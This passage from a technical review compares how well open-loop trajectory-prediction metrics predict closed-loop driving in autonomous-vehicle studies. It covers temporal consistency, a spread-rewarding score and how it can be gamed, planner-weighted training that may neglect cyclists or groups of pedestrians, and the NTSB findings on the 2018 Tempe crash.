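The experiments used two planners. RVO (reciprocal velocity obstacles) rules out velocities that would lead to a collision and picks the remaining one closest to its target velocity. DESPOT searches a tree of possible futures, in which the car can accelerate, brake or hold its speed at each step. Both controlled only the car's speed, up to 6 metres per second, along a 50-metre path.

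In each experiment, the car drove 50 scenarios with each predictor. The driving score is the average of safety, efficiency and comfort, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. Because DESPOT rarely caused collisions, the safety part counts the time steps at which another agent is within a metre of the car.

| Predictor | ADE on recorded data (m) | Driving score with RVO |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.637 | 0.764 |
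| HiVT | 0.692 | 0.766 |
| LSTM | 0.859 | 0.697 |
| Social LSTM | 0.963 | 0.704 |
| Constant acceleration | 1.005 | 0.775 |
| Constant velocity | 1.020 | 0.737 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.291 | 0.746 |
| Social nearest neighbours | 1.309 | 0.765 |

LaneGCN and HiVT are neural networks that use the road map, and the LSTMs are an older type of network. The nearest-neighbour methods forecast from the most similar past paths, and the "social" versions also account for surrounding agents. LaneGCN's ADE is half that of social nearest neighbours, but the car drove equally well with both. Across all eight predictors, the correlation between ADE and driving score is 0.02.

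Tran and colleagues then computed ADE from the predictions made while the car was driving, comparing them with what the simulated agents went on to do. This driving ADE followed the driving score much more closely. They also tried other changes to the recorded-data ADE, and measured how far each one moved its correlation with driving towards −1, where the predictor with the lowest error always drives best. The correlations in brackets follow from their figures:

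| Change | Improvement with RVO | Improvement with DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| None (recorded-data ADE) | – (0.00) | – (+0.65) |
| Include agents with missed observations | −0.22 (+0.22) | 0.16 (+0.49) |
| Count only agents that may affect the plan | 0.17 (−0.17) | 0.20 (+0.45) |
| Score the best of several paths (minADE) | 0.70 (−0.70) | 0.45 (+0.20) |
| Measure ADE while driving (dynamics gap) | 0.77 (−0.77) | 1.16 (−0.51) |
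| Total needed to reach −1 | 1.00 | 1.65 |

The improvements add up to 1.42 for RVO and 1.97 for DESPOT, more than the totals, because each is measured separately by making a single change from the same starting point, recorded-data ADE. If two changes both correct the rank of the same misjudged predictor, the sum counts that correction twice. Tran and colleagues say that the dynamics gap "accounts for 77.0%" of the inconsistency with RVO, but by the same calculation the use of minADE accounts for 70%.

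With RVO, the table does not show that the dynamics gap matters more than scoring several paths, because the difference between −0.70 and −0.77 is negligible for eight predictors. With DESPOT, the dynamics gap clearly has the largest effect, but a correlation as strong as −0.51 among eight predictors would arise by chance about one time in five. For FDE, which gave similar results, Tran and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 with RVO and 0.17 with DESPOT.

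The third row, prediction asymmetry, is the closest the study came to testing a planning-aware metric. It gives some agents a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. This weighting helped a little with both planners, but with DESPOT the car still drove better when it used predictors with larger errors. The weights came from a simple choice among the nearest agents, not from the planner, so the result provides little evidence about PKL or counterfactual weights.

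Driving ADE also has drawbacks as a replacement for recorded-data ADE. It comes from the same drives as the driving score, so bad driving can cause high ADE as well as result from it. For example, a car that brakes erratically may make the traffic around it harder to predict. The simulations needed to compute driving ADE also already provide the driving score itself. Driving ADE is mainly useful for diagnosis, since it can help show whether a car drove badly because of its predictions.

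Tran and colleagues also checked that their simulated recordings resemble real ones. Ten predictors had similar relative errors on both, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 for ADE. Because this check compares only recordings, it does not show that the simulated drivers react to the ego vehicle as real ones would. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the gap between simulation and reality remains.

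### Computing time

In the experiments above, the simulator waited until the planner had made a fixed number of predictions. Real traffic does not wait, so Tran and colleagues also gave DESPOT limited time for each step. The columns show its driving score when it had to keep up with real time, and when it had ten and thirty times as long:

| Predictor | Time per prediction (s) | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
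|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | 0.014 | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | 0.024 | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |
| Social nearest neighbours | 0.248 | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

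In real time, the rankings by driving score and by speed are almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Tran and colleagues describe a trade-off in which accuracy matters more as the planner gets more time. There are some signs of this, since HiVT's score rises by 0.137 from the first column to the last, while constant velocity's rises by only 0.008. But even in the last column, the rank correlation with speed is 0.88, and constant acceleration still beats the two most accurate predictors.

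This is probably because DESPOT needs new predictions throughout its search. A thirtieth of a second allows about 33 constant-velocity predictions but only one from HiVT. A full second allows about 1,000 and 42 respectively, so HiVT still makes far fewer. RVO makes one prediction per step, and its results were the same whatever the time limit. How much a slow predictor worsens driving therefore depends on how often the planner calls it and on the hardware.

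Open-loop metrics, including planning-aware ones, don't account for the time a predictor takes to run, because a recorded frame stays the same however long that is. Training with weights from the planner doesn't make the predictor slower on the road, since the extra planner runs happen only during training.

### Seven predictors and an oracle in replayed traffic

If a car drives as well with a small predictor as with a large one, there is less need to trade accuracy for speed. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, tested this with three modern neural predictors, MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot. They also built a "mini" version of each, with 86%, 74% and 50% fewer parameters. For comparison, they added kinematic forecasts, which extend an agent's present motion, and an oracle that gives the planner the agents' actual future motion.

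The experiment used 50 scenes of 15 seconds in nuPlan, chosen because the paths of the ego vehicle and another agent crossed or merged at nearly the same time. Most recorded driving is too uneventful to show differences between predictors. Each scene is scored from 0 to 1, and it scores 0 if the ego vehicle is at fault in a collision or leaves the drivable area.

The planner MPCC (model predictive contouring control) uses only the most likely path predicted for each agent. Its extension, RBMPCC, makes separate plans for different possible futures, all starting the same way, so that the car can delay its decision until the situation is clearer. For example, it can keep going with a plan ready to brake if the car alongside changes lane.

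| Predictor | minADE on held-out recordings (m) | minADE in simulation (m) | MPCC score | MPCC collisions | RBMPCC score | RBMPCC collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.693 | 10% | 0.836 | 4% |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
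| AutoBot | 0.60 | 1.07 | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.580 | 14% | 0.805 | 4% |
| Kinematic, one path / six paths | 3.89 / 2.23 | 2.93 / 1.52 | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of predictor. RBMPCC scored 0.748 with kinematic forecasts, while MPCC scored 0.746 with perfect knowledge of the future. Even with that knowledge, MPCC had at-fault collisions in 6 of the 50 scenes, so wrong predictions cannot explain many of its failures.

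Accuracy made little difference to MPCC. Kinematic forecasts, which have by far the largest errors, tied with MTR for the best score of any real predictor, though they also led to the most collisions. With RBMPCC, the kinematic forecasts did worst and the oracle did best, but the neural predictors did not rank in order of minADE. Bouzidi and colleagues found that RBMPCC kept driving well until the error in simulation exceeded about 1.3 metres.

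With RBMPCC, MTR-Mini scored 0.850 and MTR scored 0.818, even though MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters. But one scene can change the average score by up to 0.02, so two scenes could account for the whole difference. MTR-Mini was at fault in one collision and MTR in four, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance 36% of the time. The experiment supports using smaller models because it found no benefit from larger ones, but it does not show that smaller models drive better.

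Bouzidi and colleagues had the other agents in these simulations replay their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did, so that every predictor would face the same traffic. Reactions by other drivers therefore cannot explain why prediction accuracy did not track driving performance. Part of the dynamics gap remains, because the ego vehicle still leaves its recorded path and meets the others at different distances and speeds. Tran and colleagues' remedy of measuring the error during the drive did not help here. MPCC's driving performance was also unrelated to the error in simulation, even when Bouzidi and colleagues counted only the predicted path that MPCC used.

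*NAVSIM* (2024) reports a similar result for whole planners. In its closed-loop simulations, replacing the replayed vehicles with ones that follow the Intelligent Driver Model had little effect on how closely open-loop scores tracked closed-loop scores. These vehicles react only by adjusting their speed to whatever is ahead, whereas the crowded streets in SUMMIT allow much more interaction. How much other agents' reactions matter probably depends on how dense the traffic is and how the simulator models it.

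### Predictions that change from moment to moment

A car makes a new prediction many times a second, and successive predictions for the same agent can contradict one another. Suppose two predictors each misjudge a cyclist in 10 of 20 frames. One is wrong for the first second and right for the next, while the other alternates between right and wrong. If each wrong prediction is equally far off, the two have the same ADE. They would also have the same PKL if each wrong prediction changed the plan by the same amount, because PKL scores each moment separately. But the car using the first predictor brakes once, a second late, while the car using the other repeatedly brakes and releases the brakes.

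Bouzidi and colleagues measure this temporal consistency as the distance between two successive predictions of an agent's position at the same future moment, divided by the agent's speed:

$$\text{TC} = \frac{\big|\hat{x}_{t|N} - \hat{x}_{t+1|N-1}\big|}{v_t}.$$

Here $\hat{x}_{t|N}$ is the position predicted at time $t$ for $N$ steps ahead, and lower is better. AutoBot and AutoBot-Mini scored 5.46 and 6.13, while the other four neural predictors scored between 2.61 and 3.18. MPCC also drove much worse with the two AutoBots than with the other four. Across all six, the rank correlation between steadier predictions and a better planner score is 0.90 for MPCC and 0.43 for RBMPCC. This makes sense because MPCC has to replan whenever the most likely path changes, while RBMPCC has already planned for several paths.

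Tran and colleagues, by contrast, found that temporal consistency was only weakly correlated with driving performance for both RVO and DESPOT. The choice of planner may explain the difference. RVO keeps nothing from one time step to the next and looks only a short way ahead, so a change in a distant prediction hardly affects it. DESPOT samples many futures and adds random noise to them, which should reduce the effect of small changes. MPCC optimises a whole path around a single forecast, and Bouzidi and colleagues show a case in which changing forecasts made the car jerk and made it harder for the optimiser to find a solution.

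The evidence for consistency is also weaker than a correlation of 0.90 suggests. The six predictors are three designs in two sizes, and most of the correlation comes from AutoBot. AutoBot's probabilities had a much worse log-likelihood than the other models'. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that this may make its predictions unsteady, because the most likely path changes often when several paths have similar probabilities. The kinematic forecasts were the steadiest, at about 1.1, but scored no higher with MPCC than MTR did.

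The measure also has a problem, because agents that are barely moving probably dominate the average. Dividing by a speed close to zero gives a large value even when the change is small. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, MTR's average of 2.61 would mean that the predicted position jumped by 26 metres in a tenth of a second, which is implausible. A direct test would be to smooth AutoBot's predictions over time, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether MPCC drives better.

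### Rewarding spread in critical scenes

RBMPCC can use several predicted paths, which suggests that a good predictor should cover what an agent might do as well as what it is most likely to do. *Measuring What Matters*, by Longchao Da and three colleagues, builds this into a score called ED-Eva:

$$\text{score} = P_c \cdot \text{GAD} - (1 - P_c)\cdot \text{ADE}.$$

$P_c$ is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical. GAD measures how widely the predicted paths spread. At each future time step, the method fits a mixture of bell curves to the predicted positions, combines the curves into one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and takes $\sqrt{\det \Sigma}$, which is proportional to the area of an ellipse around the predictions.

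Da and colleagues tested the score on 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes, using three predictors and a single planner. These are the correlations with overall driving performance, with the sign of ADE reversed so that a useful score should have a positive correlation:

| Score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Spread alone (GAD) | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
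| ED-Eva | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

The six displacement measures in the study all had correlations with driving performance between −0.34 and −0.42. ED-Eva was the only score whose correlation had the expected sign for all three predictors, but it accounted for only 3% to 7% of the variation in driving performance. Spread alone had the strongest correlations, but their sign differed between predictors, so more spread is not reliably better. Without the network that estimates $P_c$, ED-Eva's correlation was negative for two of the three predictors.

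For each predictor, these correlations show whether the car drove better in the scenes where that predictor scored higher. But an engineer choosing between MTR and Wayformer needs to know whether the car drives better on average with the predictor that has the better average score, and three predictors are too few to answer that.

Comparing results across scenes also puts ADE at a disadvantage. In a stationary queue, almost any predictor has an ADE close to zero, but the car makes no progress. On an open road, agents travel further, so errors in metres are larger, while the car drives fast and smoothly. This alone could produce the negative correlations, and the study's separate figures are consistent with it, since scenes with a higher ADE also had better efficiency and less jerk. Similarly, $P_c$ mostly describes the scene and not the predictor, so some of ED-Eva's advantage may come from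 measuring how easy each scene is to drive in. Da and colleagues do not report the correlation for $P_c$ alone, which would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

### Can a predictor cheat by spreading its paths?

A predictor can raise its ED-Eva score without becoming more useful. Suppose it moves all its predicted paths $k$ times as far from the true path. The ADE over those paths becomes $k$ times as large, but GAD measures an area, so it becomes $k^2$ times as large:

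$$\text{score}(k) = P_c\,k^2\,\text{GAD} - (1-P_c)\,k\,\text{ADE}.$$

Whenever $P_c$ is above zero, the first term eventually wins. Da and colleagues give an example of a widely spread forecast with a GAD of 0.346. If its ADE is 1 metre and $P_c$ is 0.5, the score changes as follows:

| Paths moved outwards by a factor of | Spread term | Error term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
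| 2 | 0.69 | −1.00 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 4.33 | −2.50 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 17.30 | −5.00 | 12.30 |

The last forecast is wrong by 10 metres on average and has by far the best score. Da and colleagues suggest limiting GAD to the area an agent could reach at the legal speed limit. That would stop the score from growing without limit, but in critical scenes a predictor might still score best by scattering paths over the whole reachable area. A planner that acted on such a forecast would have to stop for everyone. Nothing indicates that the three predictors in the study got their scores this way, since none was trained on ED-Eva. The problem would arise if a public benchmark ranked predictors by this score or someone used it as a training objective.

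minADE has a similar weakness, because a predictor loses nothing by adding unlikely paths as long as one of them is close to the truth. Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024), in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, show that scores which take the best of several paths are not strictly proper, meaning that a forecast other than the true probabilities can do just as well. They recommend the energy score instead:

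$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}\lVert X - y\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert,$$

where $y$ is the true position, $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, and lower is better. The first term is the average error, and the second gives credit for spread. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the movements of wild animals, uses it partly because it needs only samples from a forecast and not a formula for its probabilities. When a forecast spreads too widely, the first term rises by more than the second reduces the score, as *Schrödinger's Cat* (2026) points out, so scattering paths doesn't pay.

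For the woman at the kerb, the two possible endpoints are 8.5 metres apart. If the predictor gives crossing a probability $p$, its energy score is $8.5\,(1-p)^2$ if she crosses and $8.5\,p^2$ if she walks on. Lower scores are better. Suppose 20% of people in her position cross. The average score is then 1.36 for a predictor that gives crossing the correct probability of 20%, 1.70 for one that gives it 0%, and 2.13 for one that gives it 50%.

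The energy score, however, doesn't take the car's plan into account, so it counts a pedestrian behind the car as much as one ahead. Multiplying each agent's score by a weight would change that. As with weighted likelihood, the score would remain proper only if the weight did not depend on what the agent went on to do.

### Testing planning-aware scores by driving

Very few studies test planning-aware metrics themselves in closed loop. For detectors, the main one is *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, by Tim Schreier and three colleagues. They remarked in 2023 that nobody who proposed such a metric had shown that it follows driving performance more closely than mAP does. They trained eight lidar detectors, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and drove all 16 versions on 36 routes in CARLA with a neural planner called PlanT. These are the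 sizes of the correlations with CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, and with the number of collisions:

| Detector score | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Distance between the plans' endpoints | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The last two scores, the planning-aware ones, did worse than NDS in conditions that should have favoured them. Schreier and colleagues computed them with the same planner that drove the car, on frames logged during the drives, so a dynamics gap cannot explain the result.

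With only 16 detectors, however, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.784 correlation runs from about 0.47 to 0.92, which includes NDS's 0.852. The gap is wider for collisions. Weighting average precision by closeness to the car, which requires no planner, raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that such weights favour defensive cars, which crash less but complete less of their route.

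There is even less evidence about predictors. Across McAllister and colleagues' nine models on the CARLA street, the rank correlation with collisions is 0.69 for control error and 0.64 for ADE, but nine models are too few to show which measure is better. No published study seems to have ranked a set of predictors by PKL, TIP or planning sensitivity and then driven a car with each of them.

Research on whole planners gives some reason to think that an open-loop score can predict closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners tested both on recordings and in CARLA. For seven planners, the distance between planned and recorded paths did little to predict the CARLA driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the correlation calculated from their printed figures is −0.14, and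 neither differs reliably from zero. For eight planners, the NAVSIM score, which rates planned paths for safety, progress and comfort, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score, even though NAVSIM replays the other agents' recorded paths.

This suggests that a score can track driving quality despite the dynamics gap if it rates a plan's consequences, as regret does, instead of its distance from another plan. But the eight planners are a small sample, and the NAVSIM score rates plans, not predictions. Its progress component alone had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, compared with 0.45 for its collision component, partly because the closed-loop test penalises slow driving heavily. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, came fifth in closed loop, though it might have come first under another definition of good driving.

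In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found an even weaker link between offline errors and driving performance in simulation than earlier studies had. A metric based on the model's uncertainty improved the correlation by over 13%.

Most of these comparisons involve too few models to rank metrics that are similarly good. A study would need about 160 predictors per metric to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a metric whose true correlation with driving is 0.7 from one whose correlation is 0.5, at the usual 5% significance level. Scoring the same predictors with both metrics would reduce this number, perhaps to a few dozen, but the studies that tested driving with different predictors or detectors used between 3 and 16. A study would also have to test each predictor with several planners, since the results for MPCC and RBMPCC differ so much.

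## Road users whom the current planner ignores

A predictor trained with weights from one planner may work well with that planner and badly with the next. Predictions for neglected agents, the road users that the current planner does not react to, get little or no weight in training. This does not harm the car's driving if the planner is right to ignore them, but if it should react to them, training can pass its mistake on to the predictor.

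### How a planner's mistake could reach the predictor

The argument has five premises:

1. The training weights come from the planner that the car uses now.
2. An agent gets little or no weight if changing its predicted path leaves that planner's output the same.
3. The planner sometimes ignores an agent that it should react to.
4. The predictor becomes less accurate for agents with little weight.
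5. A later planner, or the same planner in a new situation, relies on the predictions for those agents.

If all five hold, training with the planner's weights can lead to crashes that ordinary training would have prevented. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, though parts of it have appeared in print.

The counterfactual weights of McAllister and colleagues depend on the planner by definition. If none of an agent's sampled paths changes the planner's controls, the agent's weight is exactly zero. Attention weights can become very small but never reach zero, and the weights that Ivanovic and Pavone suggest never fall below 1.

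In *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation*, Refaat, Ding and colleagues at Waymo (2019) rank the agents around a self-driving car by their influence on its planner. The car can then use its most computationally demanding models on the highest-ranked agents and less demanding, possibly less accurate ones on the rest. The simplest ranking would use the car's reactions in the previous planning cycle, but Refaat and colleagues warn that this could cope badly with newly detected agents and sudden changes in behaviour. They instead train a separate ranking model that is fast enough to run before every planning cycle. Their warning raises the same worry about neglect over fractions of a second, whereas a predictor's training weights can affect its forecasts for months.

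How often planners wrongly ignore an agent is unknown. The best reason to think such mistakes are rare is that a company would presumably test its planner thoroughly before using it as a source of weights. But even people disagree about which agents matter. To build the benchmark in *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people watch each of many Waymo recordings and mark every agent that influenced the self-driving car. Of the agents marked by at least one person, 24% were marked by only one. Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions, which told people to include an agent if they were unsure.

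### Does the predictor get worse for neglected agents?

The evidence is thin. McAllister and colleagues' predictor had a far higher average displacement error (ADE) when they trained it on control error alone, but that objective omits likelihood. Compared with training on plain likelihood, ADE was 0.05 metres higher with the maximum counterfactual weight, which could be due to chance, and 0.2 metres higher with the mean weight, which is clearly more than chance.

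These figures are averages over all pedestrians, so they could hide a larger loss of accuracy for some. Suppose ADE fell by 0.4 metres for the tenth of pedestrians with the highest weights. If ADE over all pedestrians still rose by 0.05 metres, it must have risen by an average of 0.1 metres for the other nine tenths. The most direct test would be to compare ADE for pedestrians with high and low weights, but McAllister and colleagues do not report it separately for these groups.

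An example with a weight of exactly zero contributes nothing to training, however large the network is. If the planner ignores all cyclists, the predictor can only apply to them what it has learned from other agents, which may not be enough. The main objection is that a large network has enough capacity to predict everyone well. Byrd and Lipton found that the influence of weights fades in networks that can fit all their training data. This supports the objection when weights are above zero, but it would also mean that the weights bring little benefit.

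Some evidence suggests that a predictor can improve by concentrating on fewer agents. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), a model's predictions for the self-driving car improved when it stopped predicting the less interactive agents and used them only as context, as long as it still predicted at least the three most interactive ones. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, found that a few neighbouring agents improved a model's forecast of a road user while a larger number worsened it, so the two effects nearly cancelled.

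It matters which agents are ignored, however. Roelofs and colleagues trained a model to predict the paths of all agents, including the self-driving car, while randomly deleting some of the surrounding agents, and then tested it on the self-driving car's path. Deleting only stationary agents improved the model's minADE from 0.900 to 0.819 metres, but deleting agents of any kind worsened it to 0.948. McAllister and colleagues hope that their objectives will help predictors in unfamiliar conditions by training them to ignore misleading information, which could happen if the planner ignores the right agents. None of these experiments measured how well a model predicts the agents it has learned to ignore.

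### Would retraining solve the problem?

A company could retrain its predictor whenever it changes the planner. If the new planner reacts to cyclists, retraining gives cyclists weight again, and the old recordings still contain them. Retraining therefore works well for planned updates, though the company has to test the predictor again each time.

Suppose engineers developing a new planner try a version that takes account of cyclists, but test it with the old predictor, which was trained for a planner that ignores them. The forecasts for cyclists are poor, so the car brakes when it shouldn't, and the new version scores worse than the old one. The engineers may conclude that reacting to cyclists doesn't help and keep the old planner. This is a conjecture, but retraining the predictor for each candidate planner before comparing them would be a simple precaution.

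Retraining also does not help if the planner stays the same but the situation changes. A planner may correctly ignore an agent on every recorded route but need an accurate forecast of a similar agent on a diversion.

### A cyclist beside the car

Suppose a planner discards every agent that is outside the ego vehicle's lane at the moment of planning, including a cyclist in the cycle lane on the right. The counterfactual method draws ten futures for the cyclist, and in two of them he swerves in front of the car. Because the planner has already discarded him, it produces the same controls for all ten futures, and the method gives him a weight of zero.

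His weight would be zero until he crosses the line, even in a recording where he does swerve. The predictor would therefore learn from the moments when he is already in front of the car, but not from the seconds before, when a glance over his shoulder or a parked van ahead of him might have indicated that he was about to swerve.

A planner that checks whether predicted paths enter its lane would instead brake in response to the two swerving futures, and the cyclist would get a high weight. In this example, the current planner ignores the cyclist because it filters agents by their present position, which is tempting because it saves computing time.

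Now suppose a new planner can turn right across the cycle lane. The cyclist is 15 metres short of the point where the paths cross and riding at 6 metres per second, so he will arrive in 2.5 seconds. If the neglected forecast puts his speed at 4 metres per second, it will place him 5 metres short of that point when he reaches it. The planner may then turn when the gap is too small and hit him.

This case follows from McAllister and colleagues' formula, but they do not discuss it. It involves cyclists, who were more likely than cars or pedestrians to be labelled in CausalAgents as influencing the self-driving car. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that this is because cyclists usually share the road with the car and are less likely to stay within the road's boundaries.

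### Two people crossing together

Suppose two pedestrians step into the road side by side, and the planner brakes at 3 m/s². If the counterfactual method moves one of them back to the sidewalk, the planner still brakes for the other. Neither replacement changes the controls unless a sampled path takes one of them across closer to the car. Without such a path, both pedestrians get zero weight, even though the car would not brake at all if the predictor missed both.

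Roelofs and colleagues, including Refaat, published this objection to methods that remove one agent at a time, and directed it at Refaat and colleagues' ranking system. The general formula that Refaat and colleagues published doesn't have this weakness, because it compares a plan for an empty road with a plan for a road containing only the agent being ranked. Either pedestrian alone would make the car brake, so both would count as important. Applying the objection to McAllister and colleagues' training weights is a direct inference, since their method also changes one agent and keeps the rest the same.

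Adding agents one at a time fails in the opposite case. Suppose the car can steer around one pedestrian without braking but has to brake if there is one on each side. Either pedestrian alone then seems to have no effect on braking.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle both cases. Jost and colleagues use them to measure how neighbouring agents affect a prediction, but the same formula can measure how agents affect a plan. Let $N$ be the set of agents and $v(S)$ the braking that the planner chooses when it receives only the agents in $S$. The Shapley value of agent $i$ is its average effect over all the orders in which one could add the agents:

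$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

With two pedestrians, each is added first in half of the orders and second in the other half. The three methods give each pedestrian these values, in m/s²:

| Method | Either pedestrian alone makes the car brake | Only both together make it brake |
|---|---|---|
| Change one, keep the other | 0 | 3 |
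| Add one to an empty road | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An exact calculation for 20 agents would take more than a million planner runs. Jost and colleagues mention an approximation that samples random orders of the agents. With ten orders, it would take 192 planner runs, slightly fewer than the 201 needed for counterfactual weights with ten samples per agent, but its estimates would be rough.

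Giving groups zero weight may do little harm if the predictor can learn about crossing from people who cross alone, but it can learn only from groups how people follow one another into the road. An additional check that replaces all the agents at once would be a remedy that takes less computation than Shapley values. If this changes the controls although no single replacement does, the method has missed a group that affects the plan.

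### A crossing that the predictor never samples

The woman at the kerb gets weight in an uneventful recording only if the predictor samples a future in which she crosses. With ten samples, this becomes unlikely as the predicted chance of crossing falls. If a crossing changes the braking by 3 m/s², her average weights are:

| Predicted chance of crossing | Chance that any of ten samples crosses | Weight if she walks on | Weight if she crosses |
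|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.29 | 3.00 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.003 | 3.00 |

If the predictor assigns zero probability to a person crossing, that person has no weight until someone similar crosses in the training data. If one in 10,000 such people crosses, a dataset with 10,000 of them has a 37% chance of containing no crossing.

If the data contain no crossings, ordinary likelihood training cannot learn about them either, but it still trains the predictor on how the pedestrian walks along the sidewalk. When her weight is zero, nothing keeps her forecast accurate, and it may drift. If it drifts into the road, the planner reacts to the samples and her weight rises above zero again. Her forecast can therefore stay wrong only in ways that do not affect the current planner. This correction is the best reason not to worry about neglect, as long as the planner reacts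 to the right agents. It fails for the cyclist because that planner does not react to him, no matter where the forecast puts him.

Once a crossing appears in the training data, it gets close to the maximum weight, which can make the predicted chance of a crossing too high. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the formula for the maximum of ten samples implies that training would settle at a predicted chance of about 0.3%, some thirty times too high. The predictor could therefore ignore a danger when the data contain no recording of it, but exaggerate it after a single recording is added.

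One remedy would be to supplement the predictor's own samples with a fixed path straight across the road. The woman would then get weight however low a probability the predictor assigned to her crossing. But so would everyone else near the kerb, which would make the weights less useful for identifying who is likely to matter.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report on the crash describes a mistaken assumption about pedestrians in the design of the automated driving system.

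The failure came from how the system assigned goals to objects and tracked them. It did not involve training with weights from a planner, and McAllister and colleagues published their method four years later.

The system first classified each object and then predicted its path from a typical goal for that class and from its previous positions. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's previous positions. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

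| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
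| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB writes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Even so, if the system had classified the woman as a pedestrian throughout, it might have predicted from her observed velocity that she would cross away from a crosswalk, although it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing.

Several other failures contributed to her death. When the system recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, as designed. Uber's system also deactivated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations Volvo simulated. The safety operator had been streaming a television show and was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the collision.

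Uber later changed the system to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through software from September 2018, which included this change and others. Uber reported that the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact.

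The crash shows how long a wrong assumption about road users can go unnoticed in testing. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day on a roughly 500-foot stretch of the same road, although a nearby event probably raised the number. Many uneventful drives are therefore weak evidence that a planner ignores only the agents it can safely ignore.

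But the argument about neglected agents does not apply to the woman in Tempe, because the planner was designed to respond when a predicted path crossed the car's own, and it had room to do so. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres even within the system's limits on braking and jerk. Replacing a correct forecast of her path with a stationary one would have changed the controls, so counterfactual training on a similar recording would have given her a high weight and might have helped in this case.

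The problem would have been worse if the engineers had built the same assumption into the planner, for example by having it ignore pedestrians away from crosswalks. Those pedestrians would then have had zero weight in training, so the predictor would not have learned to forecast their movements well. Correcting the planner later would not have been enough, because it would still have received poor forecasts for those pedestrians.

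### Which safeguards cover the hard cases

The following comparison is an inference from how each safeguard works, since nobody seems to have tested them on cases like these:

| Safeguard | Cyclist beside the car | Two people crossing | Crossing never sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum weight, or added likelihood | Keeps him in training | Keeps both in training | Keeps her in training, but adds no crossings |
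| Several planners | Helps if one of them reacts to him | No help if each planner brakes for either person | No help, because the samples stay the same |
| Cost learned from human driving | Extra weight if he is the nearest agent | Extra weight for the nearer person only | Extra weight if she is the nearest agent |
| Human labels | Helps if he influenced the driver | Should cover both | Helps if someone marked her as relevant |
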